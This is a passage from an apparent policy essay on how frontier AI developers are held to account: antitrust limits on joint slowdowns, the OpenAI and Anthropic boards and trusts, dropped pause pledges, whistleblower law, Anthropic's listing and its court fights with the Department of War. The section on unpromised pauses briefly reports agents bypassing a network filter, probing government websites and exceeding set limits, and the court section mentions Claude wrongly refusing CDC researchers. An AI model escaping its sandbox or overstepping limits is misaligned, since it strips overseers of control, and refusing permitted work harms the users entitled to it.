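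The objection is therefore strong against rules that require permanent control over a model, but much weaker against a duty to test it before release, since any developer can test a model before publishing its weights. The developer of an open model would have to pass a stricter test, because it cannot recall the weights once they are published.

### What would show capture

AI companies' lobbying only partly fits Stigler's prediction that incumbents will support the rules that protect them. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes a political fund called Leading the Future that raised over $100 million to oppose state AI rules. Its donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill on frontier AI safety. Meta set up two funds of its own.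 Incumbents would be unlikely to spend so much to stop safety rules if those rules mainly protected them.

The lobbying does fit a different kind of capture, in which an industry gets weak rules that replace strong ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single national standard and asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, which he signed (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its president said that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This may be true, but it is also the argument a large company would choose.

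Anthropic has supported more regulation than most of its rivals, so the charge of using rules to shut out competitors applies mainly to it. Better evidence for the charge would be that it backed rules it already met while opposing equally useful ones that would cost it money. Rules that exempted existing models but not new ones would also be suspicious, as would a licensing board that included incumbents' staff. After a rule took effect, the clearest sign of capture would be fewer new competitors without any fall in incidents.

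An industry that has captured its regulator may still need rules. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board that had kept new ones out, but it left the safety regulator in place. New airlines entered, fares fell, and flying kept getting safer.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can improve safety even without regulation. He calls this a "race to the top" and describes it in most detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a company becomes known for a responsible practice, talented people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks each recruit who mentions such a practice to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy published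 safety research directly.

Competition for researchers can check conduct that doesn't affect customers. Researchers are scarce, so an employer that ignores their concerns has more trouble hiring and keeping them. But this works only for practices that job candidates can see. A recruit may know whether a company publishes its safety tests but has no easy way to find out whether anyone acted on the results.

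Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, which outsiders can't check, and he founded the company that benefits from the story. The history of safety policies provides a partial test. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, though no law required either company to. Days later, 16 companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish such policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI released theirs that month, though xAI's was a draft. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

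The first two followers fit Amodei's account, although the British government had also asked developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. The companies that published in February 2025 were probably responding to the deadline. So the race to the top may explain why a practice starts to spread, while government pressure explains much of why nearly every company eventually adopts it. Competition can also lower standards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because of what its rivals might do.

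Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His strategy reduces the danger only if the good practices rivals copy outweigh that acceleration. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody has measured either effect.

A clearer test would be a practice that is expensive, visible and not required by law. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If other developers accept similar delays without a law or an agreement, that will be good evidence for his theory.

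### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Most people who want AI to slow down doubt that one company can slow it alone. Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. Amodei's plan for pacing therefore has companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Pacing is the hardest case for anyone who wants both safety and competition, because it requires competitors to agree to compete less.

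Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements between competitors to limit output usually belong to this group, and that a court could easily see a joint pause as such an agreement.

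Safety may not excuse a restraint on competition, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Governments still set building codes, but the association could not impose its own ban on price bidding in the name of safety.

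Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the people at risk from AI are mostly not parties to any transaction. He also shows that the legal risk depends on how a pause is arranged. His example is a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal pact carries the most legal risk, because the features that would make it effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

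### Waivers and the current legal position

Amodei foresaw the problem in September, when he wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company was already talking to Anthropic and Google about safety and did not need a waiver to do so.

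Antitrust officials of both parties were unenthusiastic about the request. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said that AI has no exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for a cartel and told Amodei to go ahead and slow down without permission.

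Several different legal tools are available, and people often call all of them waivers.

| Tool | Who provides it | What it does | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Explain how the agencies would judge such agreements | Yes, though courts may find the guidelines persuasive |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | States whether it intends to challenge one particular plan | Yes |
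| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by filing it | Secures the rule of reason and lower damages for joint research | Yes, but for less money |
| Exemption | Congress | Removes certain agreements from antitrust law | No, if the agreement is covered |
| Legal duty to stop at set thresholds | Congress | Replaces the agreement with an order | Mostly not, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

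An agency can promise not to sue, but it can't create a new exemption, so a waiver from the government alone would have left the companies open to lawsuits from their customers. The first came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to an agreement to do so, which they say would give customers less for their money and "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Like the companies, their lawyer cited the risk of extinction, warning that AI could kill everyone if the companies were allowed to control safety through private deals.

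The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. But endorsing an essay is not the same as making an agreement, and the essay treated coordination as still needing government support. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they were harmed. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes another case, in which consumers lost to Google because they had no evidence that better search engines would have existed without its conduct. AI subscribers would similarly have to show that better models would have existed without the alleged agreement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That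 decision did not settle whether there was an illegal agreement.

Companies have had little official guidance in the meantime. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to the newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in mid-November, opposed an exemption but hoped for guidance. Rivals can probably share information about flaws and attacks, since the agencies approved such sharing for cybersecurity in 2014. No court has decided whether rivals may agree on how fast to build AI.

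### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Some lawyers think the companies chose their words badly. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said they had backed themselves into a corner, Clubic reported. They could instead have stressed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise suggests that a court would treat a promise to invest together in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. This is sensible legal advice, but wording is a poor test for everyone else, because a cartel could follow the same advice.

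The content of the agreement is better evidence. Details of a security flaw help a rival protect the public, while release dates and spending plans mostly help it decide how hard to compete. Some information does both. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Like Fable 5's distillation filter, this effort keeps powerful models away from people who might remove their safeguards, and also protects all three companies from cheap competition.

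A genuine safety agreement also differs from a cartel in how it treats a company that meets the safety standard early. The company may release its model under a safety agreement, leaving its rivals to catch up, whereas in a cartel it must wait for them. Carmakers in Europe worked together legitimately on technology to reduce emissions, but then acted as a cartel by agreeing not to clean the exhaust more than the law required, which left none of them with a competitive reason to do better. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

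By this test, some kinds of pacing look much safer than others. Under the checkpoints Holland & Knight describe, a model that shows a dangerous ability must pass certain safety tests before its developer continues. A careful company can pass sooner than a careless one, so checkpoints preserve competition and direct it toward safety. A shared cap on computing power is closer to a cartel, because a company could not earn the right to exceed it by being more careful. The best defence of a cap is that nobody yet has tests good enough to make a checkpoint meaningful. If so, that is a reason for a legislature, rather than the companies, to impose the cap, since the companies would profit from it whether or not the tests ever improved.

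An outsider should judge the members' models, because members who judge one another's models can delay a newcomer. New companies should also be able to join on the same terms. The Defense Production Act is an American precedent. It lets the government approve agreements between competitors during emergencies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the approval expires. The government used the Act in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic.

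Anthropic needs no such permission for its six-week delay, because a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement with its competitors. For the same reason, competitors have no grounds to complain if the company changes its mind.

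## Boards, staff and published commitments as checks

A promise binds an AI developer only if someone else can enforce it. Anthropic, for example, could have cancelled its six-week delay the day after announcing it. AI companies have tried several ways of giving others the power to enforce their promises.

OpenAI began as a charity, so its board had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Both also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous.

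| Device | Who can invoke it | Who can change it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, chosen by its non-profit | The directors, and two state attorneys general if the non-profit neglects its mission | The non-profit, though the attorneys general can object | The directors' names, but not their discussions |
| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees, by electing and removing directors | The trustees and stockholders together, or a large enough majority of stockholders | The trustees' names and the voting rules |
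| Public-benefit status | Stockholders with enough shares | By default, the board and a majority of stockholders | The purpose written in the charter |
| Safety framework | The company's managers and board, and California's attorney general | The company | The published text and any changes to it |

The public-benefit corporate form is the weakest of these checks. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Only stockholders can sue over how directors weigh the public's interests against stockholders' interests, and Delaware law protects directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

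### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this and no duty to maximise profits. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Many held valuable shares, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and Microsoft and several venture capital firms were also pressing for Altman's return. The board could remove Altman as chief executive but couldn't make the staff work for his replacement, so their threat of what Hirschman called "exit" overrode its formal authority.

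This could have been a useful correction if the directors were wrong, but people still dispute their reasons. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, had prompted the decision, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that safety was reportedly part of the reason, and that former directors later testified that Altman had misled them. Either way, the directors explained very little to the staff at the time, so we can learn little from the episode about what employees would do if a board showed them evidence that a model was dangerous.

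Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, draw a harsher lesson from Unilever's purchase of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts of Unilever followed, several American states sold their holdings, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had similarly "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left. Two cases are a small sample, but both boards failed because the people with the money or the skills could undo their decisions.

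In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors, and a committee of the Foundation can veto decisions about safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the change, which gives two officials outside the company grounds to intervene.

Fried doubts that this constrains the directors any more than the old structure did. He points out that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. People who approve a decision in one role are unlikely to veto it in another. He also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen any terms that got in the way of selling its shares to the public.

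### Who can overrule Anthropic's Trust

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. But the trust elects four of the seven directors, and a majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive. If they did, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

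The Trust's founding terms also let investors override it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The majority required would grow over time. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried calls this override a "kill switch" and thinks it makes the Trust workable, because trustees who fear removal will not push too far. He and AI Lab Watch both expect the trustees to give way to determined investors, but they disagree about whether that is good.

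Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 shifted much of this power to its founders. Its prospectus gives the seven co-founders a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. That share was added late, and the first draft of the prospectus left control with the Trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees vote with them.

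The founders' share can lapse only if the founders give it up, or if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days and another 450 days then pass. Even then, investors could take back the Trust's seats only with 85% of all Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*, so anyone holding just over 15% could block them. Ordinary investors can no longer use the kill switch that Fried described before the prospectus came out.

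On Mowshowitz's reading, the people who can overrule the Trust include the executives it is supposed to oversee. This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners, and it let Amodei refuse the Pentagon's terms without asking shareholders. It also protects the founders from anyone who thinks they are wrong. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Founders who want to keep control usually make the same claim to investors, but the prospectus's wording also supports Thompson's view that Anthropic's leaders trust their own judgement above anyone else's, at least about their own company. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the design "deviously self-serving".

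The trustees are limited in other ways. They choose their own successors, in consultation with the company, and serve one-year terms. They can ask Anthropic for information, but under the 2023 terms the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Only the company and groups of stockholders that are large enough and have held their stock long enough can enforce the trust agreement, so members of the public have no legal standing to complain if they think the trustees have neglected humanity.

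A lack of expertise may be a bigger problem than a lack of access. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, but he left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be excellent at questioning managers, but they would need technical advice from someone who doesn't report to those managers.

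### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, it would pause training of more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Under the new terms, Anthropic now commits to pausing only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It promised more disclosure instead, including regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. The company will grade its own progress towards those goals but doesn't treat them as binding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced ahead.

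The reasoning is coherent, and a promise that the company would break under pressure is worth little anyway. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the original promise, and a binding commitment is partly meant to hold when keeping it becomes difficult. Under the new condition, the company does not have to pause in a close race, which is when it is most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is far enough ahead, and the answer can change within months. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models struggled against OpenAI's between July and September 2026, then judged in the autumn that Anthropic clearly had the best model again. An outsider who wanted to hold the company to its policy would first have to establish whether it was far enough ahead.

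Chris Painter of METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, told *Time* he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, sees the change as part of a wider pattern in which a company founded to raise its rivals' standards adjusts to theirs instead. He also notes that the company says the new framework "can and will change".

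Publication did let critics compare the old and new versions line by line, which they could not have done with an internal policy. Since January 2026, California law has also required large developers to follow their own published frameworks and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for ignoring its promises but not for making weaker ones, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

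### Pauses that nobody had promised

Later in 2026 both companies paused some training anyway. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

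In late September OpenAI went further and said it would pause nearly all training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. Reports differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

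These decisions count against the strongest structural claim, that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop anything. The pauses were short, though, and followed embarrassing failures, so they may have been partly repairs or public relations. They also show that a developer can pause without a standing promise to do so, since Anthropic dropped its pledge in February and still held back some work in August.

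Outsiders could verify very little of this. The public can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but can't see whether OpenAI's own staff use it. A training pause is harder to check, because a data centre can run other work on the same chips. Verifying one would take the company's computing records and enough access to know what each job was for. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff, might get both. The outside researchers OpenAI let in over the summer were investigating its agents' behaviour, not auditing its training schedule.

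An outsider would have to see Anthropic's earlier schedule to know that the company had delayed pretraining. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He may be right, but an outsider cannot calculate what Anthropic would have earned from a model it didn't sell. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and he names no test result that would settle it.

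### What staff can do

Employees of AI companies see schedules, test results and arguments that outsiders cannot, and they are hard to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The OpenAI crisis showed how much power staff have when they act together, though they used it to restore a chief executive whose return also protected the value of their shares. Nobody knows whether staff would act together to stop a profitable model.

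In July 2026, senior employees of several developers raised concerns about competitive pressure in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. A letter is weaker than a threat to resign, but this one made it harder for executives to dismiss the concern as ignorance. Amodei's September essay took up the same theme under nearly the same title. He may have listened to the employees, or he may have already agreed with them.

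Jacob Coxon's resignation that September carried more weight because, NDTV reported, he left before his Anthropic shares had vested and become his to keep. But a critic who resigns can no longer see problems from the inside or object to them there. When Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure left OpenAI with one fewer internal critic, and he soon joined Anthropic.

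Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists published the terms.

California's 2026 law protects employees of AI companies who report danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

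An engineer who finds a problem while training a model may not have a job that qualifies for the law's protection. The law also does not protect people for telling the public, as Coxon did. A general fear that superintelligence could kill everyone would be hard to count as specific and substantial. The law works best for smaller claims that someone can check, such as a claim that the company reported a failed test as a pass.

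### What the stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private sale to other technology companies, and was the largest on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

A listed company has to publish audited accounts, report every quarter and answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Anthropic filed seven drafts of its prospectus before any shares traded, and along the way it removed a claim of "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". The deal lawyer who compared the drafts for The Legal 500 infers that the SEC's staff objected to claims like this. If so, an outside body questioned the company, and the company changed its account.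 This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although the claim was about sales rather than existential risk.

Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI systems as a fairly routine problem. In the same month, Amodei called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and argued for slowing down. The two documents have different purposes, but a shareholder or journalist can now ask the company to reconcile them.

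Shareholders can also sue. If Anthropic misled them about something important, such as a safeguard that did not exist, and they lost money when the truth came out, they could claim damages under securities law. The threat of such lawsuits makes false statements about safety riskier, but the damages wouldn't compensate other people whom the safeguard would have protected.

Listing also makes the public-benefit duty easier to enforce. Delaware normally lets stockholders sue over it only if they own at least 2% of the company, which at the offering price would have cost about $22 billion. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A few wealthy supporters of a safety charity could pool that much. They would still have to overcome the law's deference to directors, and they could not outvote the founders. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta, where he casts about 61% of the votes,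 and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. That August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety that activist shareholders had tried to raise for years.

The founders' control should weaken investors' pressure for growth, but contracts can also create commercial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Six weeks of the first year's payments come to about $8 billion, much of which the company owes whether or not it uses the chips. It can afford a short delay, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering. A delay of a year or more would be harder to afford, especially if customers left.

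Anthropic's listing could make its employees more or less willing to challenge the company. The offering made thousands of them millionaires on paper, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Those who can sell their shares can afford to resign, while those still waiting to sell have a reason not to alarm the market. Federal law also protects any employee of a listed company who reports suspected fraud against shareholders. An engineer whom California's law leaves out might therefore be protected for reporting that the company had misdescribed its safeguards to investors.

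The business plan may create the most direct conflict. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as placing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors, at the core of Anthropic's strategy, and says the company expects to lose to rivals without it. But Amodei wants legislation to impose speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not limit its own pace unless the whole industry does.

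Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after the listing, which suggests that it could still slow down after taking on public investors. Those investors may have made the delay easier to check. If shareholders sued, claiming that Anthropic had already decided on the delay when it sold them the stock, and a judge let the case proceed, the company could have to hand over its training schedule.

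## Governments, legislatures and courts as checks

Anthropic's founders can outvote their shareholders, but the company is still subject to government power. In 2026 the American government used its powers against the company twice. In February it tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal work and from every defence contractor, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without limits. In June it ordered Fable 5 offline. Both episodes test Thompson's fear that a company sure of its mission will end up above the state.

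### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens.

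The limits existed only as contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If the company had found out that the department had broken the terms, it could have complained or sued.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation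 and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

### Who should decide

In his March 2026 essay *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson took the government's side on the main question. He argued that an elected government has to decide how the military uses its tools, because Hegseth answers to an elected president and Amodei isn't accountable to voters. Thompson shared some of the concern about surveillance but thought Congress should write the limits. He also argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts, no state will let a private company dictate how it uses the technology, just as no state would let a company have its own nuclear weapons.

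The comparison with bombs is mostly a prediction about how states behave, and events in February confirmed it. It doesn't show that the state should win, because governments also make mistakes and need someone to resist them.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House until 2025, and other critics replied that a lawful refusal to sign a contract is a check on government. Officials who want to do something questionable need suppliers, and a supplier who refuses makes them explain themselves or look elsewhere. Ball objected to the department trying to ruin a company for saying no, though he did not dispute that it could take its business elsewhere. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists him among the outsiders who filed briefs supporting Anthropic, along with retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a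 personal capacity.

Some of the government's defenders agree with part of this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier selling the military something critical while keeping control over lawful uses of it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the disagreement is narrower than the language used in February suggested. Both sides think Anthropic could have stopped supplying the department, but they disagree about whether it could continue and attach conditions.

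Ball's argument is stronger than Thompson's while the government has other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the government had many suppliers and that no other supplier had raised such concerns, so Anthropic could withhold its own work without stopping the military from doing anything. A refusal would become a veto if one company had a model the military could not do without, and Thompson's essay is more convincing about that future company than about Anthropic in 2026.

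Anthropic once came close to asking for a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that in December 2025 the company's leaders offered to make exceptions to one of the two limits if officials called to ask at the time. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably object to calling a software company in the middle of an operation.

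### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

The law at issue in California lets the Secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for its speech. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Michael wrote the four-page official justification while he was still negotiating with the company, although the department's rules give that job to its under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". He later told the court that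 Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority reasoned that Anthropic decides how Claude behaves by training it, and so can constrain the military without changing the model again. It found that failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the designation, and it called the department's failure to follow required procedures a harmless error. The dissenting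 judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority's point about training is serious. A contract term leaves the decision with the soldier who reads it, but a model trained to refuse certain requests puts its developer's judgement into effect on the battlefield. However, there was little evidence that this had happened. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The department also tests every Claude model before using it, which should reveal many such refusals.

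Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the concern that, under the reasoning used to uphold the designation, a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection might also count as a supply-chain risk.

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The Washington ruling lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat that order as active. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

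By Bovens's definition, this was a poor way to hold Anthropic to account. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before the department wrote down its reasons. Anthropic got 30 days to appeal a decision that had already taken effect, and it saw the supporting documents only after it sued. Nobody involved checked whether the company's warnings about AI were true or whether its safeguards worked.

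Court review came much closer to accountability, but mainly for the government. Officials had to explain themselves to judges who could question the explanation and overturn the decision. They argued that the danger was too urgent for the usual procedure, as critics say Anthropic does in its warnings. The Washington judges partly accepted this argument because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Lin did not, because officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, the supposed saboteur, and were discussing how to use Mythos. Anthropic refused a contract and then took its case to court, so it did not act like an institution that thinks itself above the law.

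### The order against Fable 5

The government used export-control law to order Fable 5 offline within days of its launch, and the model was unavailable for about 18 days.

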